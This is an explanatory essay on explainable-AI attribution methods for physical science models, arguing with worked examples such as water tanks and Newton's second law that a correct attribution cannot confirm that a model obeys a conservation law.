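# Explaining a Model and Verifying That It Obeys a Known Physical Law

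## Two different questions about a trained model

Scientists and engineers use machine-learning models to predict how physical systems behave, from the weather over the next ten days to the echo a radar will pick up. Such a model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets so that the function's outputs match recorded or simulated data. In most cases nothing in the procedure enforces conservation of mass or energy, even when the data come from a system that conserves both. We can then ask two questions about the trained model. How did it arrive at a given output? And do its outputs obey the physical laws that govern the system? Explainable AI, the field that studies how models arrive at their outputs, has produced many tools for answering the first question, and people often use them to answer the second as well.

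Aurora is a weather model that takes in quantities such as temperature, wind and pressure and predicts their values some hours later. In *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*, Kasteleyn and Lucic (2026) examined what the model relies on when it processes the Great Storm of 1987, a cyclone that struck north-western Europe. They traced its internal representation of Europe back to the inputs and drew the result as a heat map, in which the brightest cells contributed most. These cells lay along the storm's head and fronts, about where a meteorologist would look. Kasteleyn and Lucic suggest only that Aurora has learned "meteorological coherence and vertical structure". Even if the map looks sensible, it doesn't show that Aurora obeys the physics. It can't rule out, for instance, that the model creates air out of nothing, because it contains no figure for the amount of air.

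That further step appears in print. In *Probabilistic Emulation of the Community Radiative Transfer Model Using Machine Learning*, Howard, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained a surrogate, a model that replaces a slower physical simulation. Theirs imitates a program that computes the infrared radiation a satellite should receive, rather than forecasting a next state. They then applied SHAP, a method that divides the credit for an output among the inputs, and they conclude in the abstract that explainable-AI methods "demonstrate that the trained emulator reproduces the relevant physics". They had also measured the surrogate's error against the original program, so the sentence may be harmless shorthand. Taken literally, though, it draws a conclusion about physics from the way credit is divided among the inputs.

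In *Interpretable machine learning in Physics*, Grojean, Paul and colleagues (2022) warned that predictive power does not guarantee that a model's mathematical structure matches the dynamics of the physical process, and they reasonably looked to explanations for confidence that results rest on well-understood theory. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, which concerns ground that slides sideways in earthquakes, says that SHAP accounts for how a model reaches a prediction, but that checking whether the prediction complies with a physical rule needs a separate method. Some users of SHAP now include this caveat themselves. *Data-Efficient Indentation Size Effect Mitigation in Steels Using Machine Learning* (2026) says its SHAP results describe how each model uses its inputs and are "not evidence of a physical mechanism".

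### Models and explanations

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as any fixed function $f_\theta$ that turns an input $x$ into a prediction $f_\theta(x)$, with parameters $\theta$ set by earlier measurements. Under this definition, Newton's law of gravitation is a model with one fitted parameter, the gravitational constant, and a neural network is a model with millions or billions. Having so many parameters makes the network flexible, but it also means that nobody can tell what the function does by looking at them.

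There are two ways around that. A designer can choose a model form that people can read, such as a short formula or a shallow decision tree. Gambhir and colleagues call this intrinsic interpretability. Or an analyst can explain a finished model's behaviour without changing the model, which is a post-hoc explanation. The heat map of Aurora is an attribution, a post-hoc explanation that gives each input a number for its contribution to one output. The next section covers how methods compute those numbers.

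Whether a person can read a model and whether the model obeys a physical law are separate questions. The formula "outflow equals 1.1 times inflow" is easy to read, but it violates conservation of water because it produces ten per cent more water than it receives. An unreadable network can conserve water exactly if its designer adds a last step that forces the totals to agree. Gambhir and colleagues list physics-informed designs among the intrinsic routes to interpretability, since a known symmetry or conservation rule helps the reader understand the model. However, building in such a rule does not by itself make the model readable.

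### Laws as constraints

To check a model against a law, someone first has to write the law as a constraint: an equation or inequality that the model's inputs and outputs must satisfy. Take three connected tanks of water with no leaks and no supply. A model receives the mass in each tank, $x = (x_1, x_2, x_3)$, and predicts the masses one hour later, $f(x)$. Conservation of mass is the equality

$$f_1(x) + f_2(x) + f_3(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3.$$

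If water also flows in and out of the system, we add the inflow to the right-hand side and subtract the outflow. A second constraint is $f_i(x) \ge 0$, because a tank cannot hold a negative amount of water. The same constraint applies to concentrations of a dissolved chemical, for which a model fitted only to minimise error can easily predict negative values.

The residual is the amount by which an output fails to satisfy a constraint. For the equality it is the predicted total minus the required total. For the inequality it is zero when the prediction is non-negative and the size of the shortfall otherwise, or $\max(0, -f_i(x))$. A residual has physical units, here kilograms, and computing this one takes only the model's input and output. Nobody needs to know what really happened in the tanks. That separates it from prediction error, and the two can disagree:

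| Mass in kg | Tank 1 | Tank 2 | Tank 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 40 | 35 | 25 | 100 |
| Actual, one hour later | 39 | 35 | 26 | 100 |
| Prediction of model A | 38 | 36 | 27 | 101 |
| Prediction of model B | 42 | 30 | 28 | 100 |

Model A's predictions are within 1 kg of the true mass in every tank, but they add up to 1 kg more water than there should be. Model B conserves mass exactly, even though its errors in individual tanks reach 5 kg.

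*PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of check to the atmosphere. It calculates the mass of dry air above each point as the surface pressure divided by gravitational acceleration, minus the water vapour in the column. The global total should stay constant over the days of a forecast.

Not every law is so strict. Each one has a domain of validity, the range of conditions in which it is expected to hold. Geostrophic balance, a relation between large-scale winds and pressure differences, depends on the Earth's rotation and breaks down near the equator, so Kasteleyn and colleagues leave out the band within 10 degrees of it. Even inside its domain the balance is approximate, and real winds depart from it a little. A forecast with a geostrophic residual of zero everywhere would be less realistic than one whose residual matches the atmosphere's own.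 The reference record that they compare forecasts with does not balance its water and energy budgets perfectly either. In practice, then, a constraint comes with a tolerance, and whoever states the constraint has to defend the tolerance too. (Gambhir and colleagues use "domain of validity" for the inputs on which a model's uncertainty stays acceptable. Here the phrase belongs to the law.)

### Four claims

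"The model obeys the physics" can mean any of several things. Four of them matter here, roughly in order of how much they demand:

1. The model predicts well: its outputs come close to what happens.
2. Its outputs satisfy a named law at the inputs that someone has tested.
3. Its outputs satisfy the law for every input in a stated set.
4. Its internal computation represents the law and uses it to produce the outputs.

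Accurate predictions limit how badly a model can break a law. If the real system conserves mass and the model is within 1 kg on each of three tanks, the predicted total is off by at most 3 kg. That limit grows with the number of outputs, and a global weather grid can have a million cells at each height. Small errors in the same direction add up across the grid. They also add up over time, since a weather model makes a long forecast by taking its own output as the next input. Kasteleyn and colleagues note that developers train these models on data and score them by error at each grid cell, which leaves "no guarantees" of agreement with known laws. Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes*, say that the outputs often violate conservation laws. *PhysXAI* (2026) calls forecasts "physical hallucinations" when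 they score well but contain physically impossible structures.

A model can also obey a law and predict badly. For example, a model that returns the three tank masses unchanged conserves mass for every input and never predicts a negative mass, but it is useless for forecasting whenever water moves.

A test checks a property at finitely many inputs. It can find a violation or make violations look rare, but it can't rule them out, because between any two tested inputs there are others that nobody tried. A verification proves that the property holds for every input in a stated set, and the bound or proof that the method returns is called its certificate. Kumar writes physical rules in the form such a proof needs. One rule is that, for all inputs in the set, the model must not predict that the ground will spread if the groundwater lies deeper than 5 metres, so a single exception violates it.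 A later section explains how a computer can prove or disprove a statement about infinitely many inputs.

The words "in a stated set" carry a good deal of weight. Kumar's set is a box of ranges for four measured quantities at sites in Christchurch, New Zealand, and the guarantees end at its walls. He also points out that a model can satisfy every rule on the list and still be wrong in other respects. (Weather forecasters use "verification" for the comparison of forecasts with what later happened, and Sha and colleagues use it that way. In this terminology such a comparison is a test.)

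Naming the law matters just as much. *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (2026) notes that a physical system has many constraints, including conservation laws, symmetries and balance relations, and that an evaluation generally has access to only some of them. Each added constraint can only shrink the set of models that pass. A model that conserves mass may therefore still break the balance between wind and pressure, so readers can't check a claim that it "is physically consistent" unless the claim names the law.

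### Why obeying a law and using it are independent

A model can obey a law for every input without using that law in its computation. Obedience depends only on which output the model gives for each input, while use depends on how the model computes those outputs, and many computations can produce the same ones. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, describe a pair of models that agree on every input but differ inside.

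One network for the tanks predicts the mass in tanks 1 and 2 as weighted sums of the three inputs. It also adds up the inputs, stores the total in an internal unit, and subtracts the first two predictions from it to get tank 3. A second network has no unit for the total. It multiplies the inputs by a three-by-three matrix of weights whose columns each sum to one, so all the incoming mass ends up in the tanks. With suitable weights, the two networks give identical outputs for every input. A proof that one conserves mass therefore also holds for the other, even though only the first computes the total and relies on it.

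Conversely, a network can use conservation of mass on every input and still violate it on some. The network that stores the total might have a final step that replaces negative masses with zero, a common precaution. If the total is 100 kg and the network predicts 70 kg and 35 kg for the first two tanks, the remainder is −5 kg. The final step changes this to 0, so the predicted masses add up to 105 kg.

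One could argue that the grid of weights contains the law, spread over its columns, but whether that counts as using the law depends on what "uses" means. A claim about internal computation therefore has to name an internal quantity and show that the output depends on it. Gambhir and colleagues caution that a second model may read a physical quantity from a network's internal values even if the network doesn't use that quantity downstream. *LAWFUL* (Chen, Parker and Arora, 2026) likewise separates whether a network has learned a law, whether its computation uses what it learned, and whether this holds throughout the law's domain of validity. It calls these "three distinct claims" and distinguishes all of them from the model's accuracy.

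### What "fidelity" refers to

Much of the confusion comes from the word "fidelity." In explainable AI, it usually means agreement between an explanation and the model it describes. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) defines it this way and gives "faithfulness" and "truthfulness" as synonyms, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, finds that authors use all three interchangeably. Engineers call a surrogate high-fidelity when its outputs match those of the simulation it replaces, which is agreement between a model and data. In *Structure-preserving fidelity diagnostics for partial differential equations* (2026), the term covers whether a trained model respects a structural property of the physics. Sahu, Sandeep and Kodamana (2026) use "physical fidelity" in the same sense for cyclone forecasts in *Does AI Learn Physics?*. The meaning of a sentence such as "we confirmed the high fidelity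 of the model's explanation" can therefore shift without anyone noticing.

From here on, faithfulness means agreement between an explanation and the model. Reliability means agreement between the model's predictions and observed outcomes or, for a surrogate, the outcomes of the original simulation. Physical consistency means agreement between the model's behaviour and a stated law over a stated set of inputs. The word "fidelity" appears only in titles and quotations.

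Faithfulness is hard to establish even on its own. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes it from plausibility, since an explanation can persuade people and still miss the computations that produced the output. For example, a heat map that highlights a storm's fronts is plausible to a meteorologist whether or not it is faithful to the model. *GeoXplain* (2026), a tool that draws such maps for weather models, includes checks on the attribution methods and a warning that passing them does not by itself establish scientific validity.

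"Conservation" also has two meanings here. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the Aurora map, starts from an output and passes its value back through the network one layer at a time. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes the method as conserving relevance, meaning that relevance is neither created nor destroyed between layers. Relevance is credit for the output, so a map can conserve it perfectly even if the model loses air at every time step.

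## What an attribution computes

Every attribution method explains a single number. A weather model returns millions, so an analyst first picks one, such as tomorrow's surface pressure over London, or adds several together. This number is $f(x)$, where $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ are the $d$ inputs. The method then gives each input $x_i$ a contribution $A_i$. Different methods can give very different contributions for the same model and $x$, often because they compare $x$ with different reference values.

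### Ways of dividing the credit

Most methods start from the gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes when $x_i$ changes slightly. Weather forecasters already compute the same quantity for physics-based models under the name adjoint sensitivity, as *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* points out. A gradient is a rate, in units of output per unit of input. Multiplying it by the value of the input turns it into an amount of output, and the result is gradient times input:

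$$A_i = x_i \,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

For a linear function such as $3x_1 + 2x_2$, multiplying each input by its gradient gives exactly what each term adds. For other functions, these contributions add up only to a linear approximation of $f(x) - f(0)$. The method therefore compares $x$ with an input of all zeros, even if the user didn't intend that comparison.

With integrated gradients, the user chooses the comparison. The user picks a baseline $x'$, and the method averages the gradient along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$ before multiplying by the distance:

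$$A_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The averaging matters where the output has levelled off. Suppose a model predicts a full reservoir for any rainfall above 50 mm. At 80 mm its gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives the rain no credit. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 mm also includes the gradients at lower rainfall, where the predicted water level is still rising, so it does give the rain credit.

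Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Start with every input at its baseline value, switch the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and note how much the output changes at each switch. The changes depend on the order of switching, so average them over all possible orders. If $N$ is the set of all inputs, this gives

$$A_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big),$$

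where $v(S)$ is the output when the inputs in $S$ have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. An exact calculation for a general model needs $2^d$ runs, which is over a million for 20 inputs, so SHAP software often approximates. Users also commonly average over many baselines drawn from the training data instead of choosing one.

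Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the Aurora map, splits each unit's credit among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed. The user chooses the rule for the split. The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominators so that units with near-zero totals don't produce extremely large values. The alpha-1-beta-0 rule passes credit only along positive contributions. In networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, the basic rule gives much the same result as gradient times input, so it has the same hidden baseline of zero.

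LIME treats the model as a black box. It samples inputs near $x$, runs the model on them, fits a linear function to the outputs and reports the coefficients.

### Two properties

Two properties matter for the conclusions people draw from attributions. A method is complete if its contributions add up to the output minus the baseline output, $\sum_i A_i = f(x) - f(x')$. It has the dummy property if it assigns zero to every input whose value never affects the output.

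| Method | Complete? | Ignored input gets zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Only for special functions, such as linear ones | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | Yes, if the function is smooth enough | Yes |
| Shapley values, other inputs at baseline values | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley values, other inputs conditioned on the known ones | Yes, relative to the average output | No |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Roughly: the credit adds up to the output itself | Depends on the rule |
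| LIME | No | Yes, up to sampling error, if it varies the inputs independently |

Shapley values are complete because, in any one order, the changes at each switch add up to the difference between the baseline output and the actual output, and so do their averages over all orders. For integrated gradients, completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, provided the gradient exists almost everywhere along the line from the baseline to the input. This condition fails for $\max(x_1, x_2)$ on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the function has no gradient where its two inputs are equal.

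Relevance propagation can break the dummy property because it depends on how a network computes its output as well as on what the output is. For example, a network with two non-negative inputs, $u$ and $w$, can compute $u + w$ in one internal unit and $w$ in another, then output the first minus the second. The output is always $u$, so $w$ has no effect on it. At $u = 2$ and $w = 3$, the alpha-1-beta-0 rule assigns all the credit for the output of 2 to the unit that holds $u + w = 5$, because the other unit's contribution is negative. It then splits that credit in the ratio 2 to 3, so $u$ gets 0.8 and the irrelevant input $w$ gets 1.2.

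Shapley values can break the property too, depending on how the method treats the inputs it has not yet switched. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) note in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the original definition of SHAP averages over the values these inputs usually take given the known ones, while the most common software ignores that dependence. Suppose two thermometers always agree and a model returns the reading of the first. The average reading is 10 degrees and today's is 20. Once we know that the second thermometer reads 20, we can infer that the first does too, so the expected output rises from 10 to 20 although the model never uses the second reading. Averaging over the two orders in which the inputs can be switched gives each thermometer 5 degrees of credit, while the common software gives 10 to the first and 0 to the second.

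The common version also has a drawback. It runs the model on a case where one thermometer reads 20 and the other 10, which never happens. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an example in which every real data point has two equal inputs. Changing a function only where the inputs differ can change its Shapley values without changing any prediction on real data.

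### Force, mass and acceleration

Suppose the model is Newton's second law, $F = m \cdot a$. Given a mass of 2 kg and an acceleration of 3 m/s², it outputs 6 newtons.

Gradient times input multiplies the gradient with respect to $m$, which is $a = 3$, by $m = 2$ to give 6. For $a$, it multiplies the gradient $m = 2$ by $a = 3$, which also gives 6. The two contributions add up to 12, twice the output, so the method is not complete here.

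Integrated gradients with baseline (0, 0) averages the gradient along the line of points $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The gradient with respect to $m$ is $3\alpha$, which averages 1.5, and multiplying by the distance of $m$ from its baseline, 2, gives 3. The gradient with respect to $a$ averages 1, and multiplying by the distance of 3 also gives 3.

Shapley values with the same baseline average the credit over the two orders in which we can switch the inputs to their actual values. If we switch the mass first, the force stays at zero because the acceleration is still zero, so the acceleration gets credit for all 6 newtons. If we switch the acceleration first, the mass gets all 6. The averages are (3, 3).

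If the baseline is instead (1, 1), the force starts at 1 newton. Switching the mass first raises it to 2, and switching the acceleration then raises it to 6. In the other order, the acceleration raises it from 1 to 3, and the mass then raises it to 6. The mass adds 1 newton in one order and 3 in the other, so its attribution is the average, 2. The acceleration adds 4 and 2, so its attribution is 3.

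| Method | Baseline | Mass | Acceleration | Sum | An additive function with the same output and contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (0, 0), implied | 6 | 6 | 12 | $3m + 2a - 6$ |
| Integrated gradients | (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 | $1.5m + a$ |
| Shapley values | (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 | $1.5m + a$ |
| Shapley values | (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 5 | $2m + 1.5a - 2.5$ |

Every row is correct for its method, but none shows that the model multiplies its inputs. The functions in the last column only add, yet each gives the same force and the same two contributions at this point. The contributions are amounts of credit and don't show how the inputs combine, which limits what even a correct attribution can establish about a law.

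### Choosing the baseline

With baseline (0, 0), the mass and the acceleration get equal credit, and with (1, 1), the acceleration gets more. These results don't conflict, because the first divides up a difference of 6 newtons and the second a difference of 5. An attribution is therefore incomplete without its baseline. *Carefully choose the baseline* (2022) addresses this choice for regression problems in geoscience.

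Physical systems rarely have a baseline as natural as the all-black picture, which is a fairly natural zero in image recognition. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* uses the Lorenz-63 system, a standard test case for chaos made up of three equations derived from a simplified model of convection. In the original coordinates, the system never visits the all-zero state in the long run. If the analyst rescales each variable to have a mean of zero, as is usual before training, the hidden baseline becomes the average state, which may not occur either. For example, averaging a thousand weather maps gives a smooth map unlike that of any actual day. A forecaster could instead choose the climatological mean for the date, a reference forecast or another forecast from the same ensemble, and each choice gives a different attribution. The straight line that integrated gradients follows can pass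 through unphysical states even when it connects two realistic ones.

On such inputs the model extrapolates, so the contributions partly describe its extrapolation. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) make this one of their main objections to post-hoc attribution in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They also object that a gradient describes an infinitesimal change, while people usually want to know what happens when an input changes a lot or disappears. They propose training the model on inputs with parts missing, so that such inputs are no longer outside its training data. Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which builds models this way, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the criticism doesn't depend on their product. The remedy is less obvious for a physical model, because air always has some pressure.

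### From an attribution to the model's behaviour

Bilodeau and colleagues proved in a 2024 *PNAS* paper that, for a large class of methods, an attribution may be no help at all in predicting something as simple as whether the model's output will rise or fall when an input rises a little. This is true even if the analyst has chosen a sensible baseline and the software has computed the contributions without error.

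A crop model whose only input is temperature shows why. The model predicts 2 tonnes per hectare at the baseline of 10 °C and 3 at today's 30 °C, so any complete method must give temperature a contribution of +1 tonne per hectare. But between those temperatures the predicted yield may rise steadily, or it may reach 4 tonnes at 25 °C and then fall. An extra degree at 30 °C would raise the yield in the first case and lower it in the second. If the yield had fallen back to 2 tonnes by 30 °C, the contribution would be zero even though the model is very sensitive to temperature there. A zero contribution therefore doesn't show that the model ignores an input, although the dummy property guarantees that an ignored input gets zero.

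The theorem extends this to many inputs. Fix an input $x$, one of its components $x_j$, and two candidate descriptions of how the output behaves as $x_j$ moves within a distance $\delta$ of its current value. A user sees the attribution and has to decide which description is right. The result needs the following conditions:

- The method is complete. It is also linear, which here means that if the model is a sum of functions of one input each, every input's contribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and the common form of Shapley values meet both requirements.
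- The inputs vary continuously, and the baseline puts some weight on values of $x_j$ just or far outside the distance $\delta$.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that follow either description near $x$ and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size qualify.

Under these conditions, whatever decision rule the user adopts,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

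Sensitivity is the worst-case probability, over the class of models, of recognising one behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the same for the other behaviour. Tossing a coin and ignoring the attribution gives 0.5 on each, which already reaches the limit. The proof works like the crop example. Bilodeau and colleagues keep the model fixed near $x$ and tilt a linear piece further away to give the difference from the baseline any value, so every local behaviour can occur with every attribution.

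The theorem does not apply to linear models, and networks trained on real data may behave much better than the worst case in their class. For a simple family of curves, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn at random, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the sign of the contribution disagrees with that of the actual slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, then moved single inputs by up to 10 per cent of their range and measured how the outputs changed. Integrated gradients and SHAP predicted the results at close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, as expected for small changes, but were also near chance on the images.

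Running a model repeatedly can test whether a small change in its inputs can move its output by more than a given amount. For a model whose output cannot change faster than its inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect, with over 90 per cent probability, whether a 5 per cent change in ten inputs can move the output by more than 1 per cent. That many runs is practical for a fast surrogate, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

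Günther and colleagues ask more broadly how much an attribution at one point narrows down what the model could be. They take all functions in some class that give the right output at $x$ and keep only those with the observed attribution. The attribution is informative if the remaining set is less able to fit random labels on a sample of points (that is, has lower Rademacher complexity) than the original set. Gradients are uninformative if we know only that the function is bounded and differentiable, because such a function can have any gradient at $x$ and still do anything else a tiny distance away. They become informative once we know limits on the gradient and on how fast it changes. Shapley values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and informative for trees of limited depth, given enough sample points.

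This definition is demanding. If a model is a sum of one function per input, its Shapley values are exactly right, since each equals the value of that input's function minus the function's average. Günther and colleagues prove that these values are still uninformative if the functions can be arbitrarily deep trees, because a correct value at $x$ doesn't constrain the functions elsewhere. The definition is the relevant standard for anyone who wants to infer the model's general behaviour from a few explained cases. The paper also suggests that a developer can make the gradient informative by guaranteeing that it changes slowly within some radius of $x$, but this guarantee takes work separate from computing the attribution.

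### Suppressors and salience

An input can receive a large contribution without carrying any information about the quantity the model predicts, even when the contribution describes the model accurately. Analysts often assume otherwise. Suppose a pressure gauge's reading drifts with the temperature of its electronics, and a second sensor records only the drift. The gauge reads 105, of which 5 is drift, so the best model subtracts the second reading from the first and predicts 100. With baselines of 100 for the gauge and 0 for the drift, the gauge contributes +5 and the drift sensor −5, although the drift alone can't predict the true pressure. Statisticians call an input a suppressor when it is unrelated to the target but a good model uses it to correct another input. A reader who took these contributions as evidence of physical causes would wrongly conclude that the drift affects the pressure.

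Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether attributions at least pick out mainly informative inputs. They made three training sets from 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In the first, 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures were partly covered by a translucent watermark, so it was a useful clue. In the second, half of each had the watermark, so it carried no information. The third had no watermarks. Networks trained on the first set relied on the watermark. Their score fell from 0.92 on similar pictures to 0.79 when the watermark no longer separated cats from dogs, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

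Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods to the same test pictures with and without the watermark. Whichever training set the network had seen, the ratio of importance in the watermark's position to the average was about two when the watermark was present and about one when it was absent. The presence of the watermark in the test picture accounted for 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method, while whether it had been a useful clue in training accounted for only 2 or 3 per cent. A simple edge-detection filter, which involves no trained model, produced similar maps.

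They also reversed the colour encoding, so that dark pixels had high values. The networks classified about as well as before, but Gradient SHAP and the epsilon rule now assigned the watermark less importance than the same area without it. Much of this follows from the formulas, which multiply by the distance from a baseline of zero, so a bright pixel counts for a lot when white is 1 and for little when white is 0.

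Clark and colleagues conclude that it is invalid to see attributions as mainly reflecting the model's behaviour, which goes further than their experiment supports. Their network reacted to watermarks even though it had never seen one in training. Its score dropped from 0.90 on clean pictures to 0.87 when half of them had watermarks, so some attribution to the watermark was correct. They also tested only one kind of network, with the attribution methods at their default settings. The experiment gives good support to the narrower conclusion that a bright patch on an attribution map is poor evidence that the network learned to use that patch as a clue. This matters for physics because storm fronts, like watermarks, have sharp edges, and a map may highlight them largely because of those edges.

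### Benchmarks with a known answer

Researchers could judge attribution methods directly if they knew each input's true contribution to the output. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, built a dataset in which these contributions are known. They generated artificial maps of sea-surface temperature with the correlations found in real ones. To compute a target from each map, they applied a separate nonlinear function to each grid cell and summed the results, so each cell's true contribution is its own term in the sum. They then trained a network to predict the target almost perfectly and compared its attributions with the true contributions.

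The comparison assumes that a network which predicts almost perfectly has learned the same function. Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) challenged this assumption in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience* by making datasets with increasingly strong correlations between cells and training several networks on each. When two neighbouring cells nearly always agree, a network can use either one, or any mixture, and predict equally well. As the correlation rose, the attributions could differ dramatically between networks. Krell and colleagues think this was mainly because the networks had learned different patterns, not because the attribution methods described them badly. If so, the attributions could be faithful to each network and still differ on which cells matter.

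Their remedy is to give credit to patches of neighbouring cells instead of single cells, which reduced the scatter substantially. But the explanation can depend on the choice of patch. In earlier work on a network that predicts coastal fog, Krell and colleagues found that grouping the inputs at different scales could lead to opposite accounts of what the model was doing.

Adding up separate terms also leaves out interactions between physical variables. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* includes them by using the Lorenz-63 equations, which contain products of variables. A small network learned to forecast the system a quarter of a time unit ahead and explained 99.99 per cent of the variance in the test data. The reference attributions came from putting the derivatives of the true equations, instead of the network's, into the attribution formulas. Each family of methods needed its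 own reference because the families measure different things. Plain gradients were almost uncorrelated with gradient times input and its relatives, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.02 when signs were included. Methods within a family also differed, as gradient times input had a correlation of 0.95 with the epsilon rule but only 0.68 with the alpha-1-beta-0 rule.

The network's sensitivities and attributions could differ most from the physical references where its forecasts were most accurate. Software computes a network's gradient essentially exactly, so for plain gradients, the difference must come from the network rather than the attribution method. The network responds to small changes differently from the system it models.

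## What follows about a law from a correct attribution

An attribution can't confirm that a model obeys a law, even when the analyst has chosen a sensible baseline and the software has computed the contributions exactly. A model that breaks the law can have the same contributions.

### Same attribution, different law

With the baseline at (0, 0), the false law $F = 1.5m + a$ from the last section has the same output and attribution as Newton's second law for a mass of 2 kg and an acceleration of 3 m/s². If we double the mass, Newton's law gives 12 newtons and the false law gives 9. We can't tell from an explanation of the first prediction alone which of the two functions the model has learned.

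A second explanation would help here, since at (4, 3) the contributions are (6, 6) for Newton's law and (6, 3) for the false one. Sometimes no number of explanations is enough. Suppose two pipes carry $x_1$ and $x_2$ kilograms of water per second into a junction, and a model predicts the outflow. Conservation of mass requires $x_1 + x_2$. A model that computes $x_1 + x_2 + 5$ predicts that 5 kg more water leaves every second than enters, yet its integrated gradients and Shapley values equal those of the correct model at every input and for every baseline. These methods use only gradients or differences between outputs, and the constant 5 affects neither. It doesn't affect gradient times input or LIME's coefficients either.

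The baseline output is the only part of the explanation that shows the model breaks the law, because the model predicts an outflow of 5 kg per second when no water comes in. The error is easy to miss if the software computes the baseline by averaging over training data. If the mean inflow in those data is 50 kg per second, the software reports a baseline output of 55, which looks wrong only to someone who knows the mean. Bar charts of average absolute contributions, a common way to summarise SHAP results, leave out the baseline output.

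Attributions given as percentages reveal even less about whether a model obeys the law. A model that computes $1.1(x_1 + x_2)$ predicts an outflow ten per cent greater than the inflow. Each pipe's contribution is ten per cent too large, but its percentage share is the same as in the correct model.

### Why this holds for any law

The general argument has three premises:

1. A law covers every input in its domain of validity and fixes a relation that the outputs must satisfy there.
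2. An attribution covers one input and splits one number, the difference between the output there and the baseline output.
3. A flexible class of models contains functions that agree wherever the attribution method looks and differ elsewhere.

It follows that some models with a given attribution break the law, even if others obey it. The third premise is easy to check for Shapley values. With a single baseline and two inputs, the method runs the model at only four points. In the Newton example these are (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 3), so changing the model's prediction for a mass of 1 kg would not change the contributions. The second premise also matters when a law relates several outputs. In the three-tank example, an attribution for the predicted mass in tank 1 contains nothing about the total, so an analyst who cares about conservation would have to add up the three predictions and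 explain the sum.

Bilodeau and colleagues grant that every summary loses information, so two different models can share one. They argue that their theorem matters because the two models can differ in exactly the respect that the user wanted to check. Conversely, two models of the same system can receive different contributions and still behave identically near the input.

A better objection is that nobody has to stop at one input. For a complete method, the contributions at every input, together with the baseline output, determine the whole function:

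$$f(x) = f(x') + \sum_i A_i(x).$$

If we know the whole function, we know whether it obeys the law. But the formula only adds the contributions to recover $f(x)$, which the model had already returned. We can compute the residual from that output and the input alone. An exact Shapley calculation needs many runs of the model to split a number that one run supplies. In practice, nobody has the attributions at every input, and a finite sample of them tests the law just as a finite sample of outputs would.

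### What a non-zero contribution can refute

An attribution also depends on the model's behaviour at the baseline and at points in between, so it can reveal a departure from a law that a single output does not. If the law fixes the output completely, we can calculate the law's own attribution and compare it with the model's. For Newton's law at (2, 3), the Shapley values are (3, 3). A model that returns the correct 6 newtons but has Shapley values of (4, 2) must depart from the law at one or more of the other three points used to calculate them, even though its residual at (2, 3) is zero.

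The simplest case is a law under which some input makes no difference. For example, the period of a pendulum doesn't depend on the mass of the bob. Suppose an attribution method gives zero to every input the model ignores and evaluates the model only at points where the law applies. If the method gives the mass a non-zero contribution to the predicted period, the model depends on the mass and so breaks the law.

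*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) formalises this. It distinguishes several meanings of "irrelevant". A function can ignore an input everywhere, ignore it near one point, or only have a zero gradient there. Each implies the next, but not the reverse. For integrated gradients, the paper proves that an input gets a contribution of zero if the function ignores it along the whole path from the baseline. A non-zero contribution therefore shows that the function uses the input somewhere along that path.

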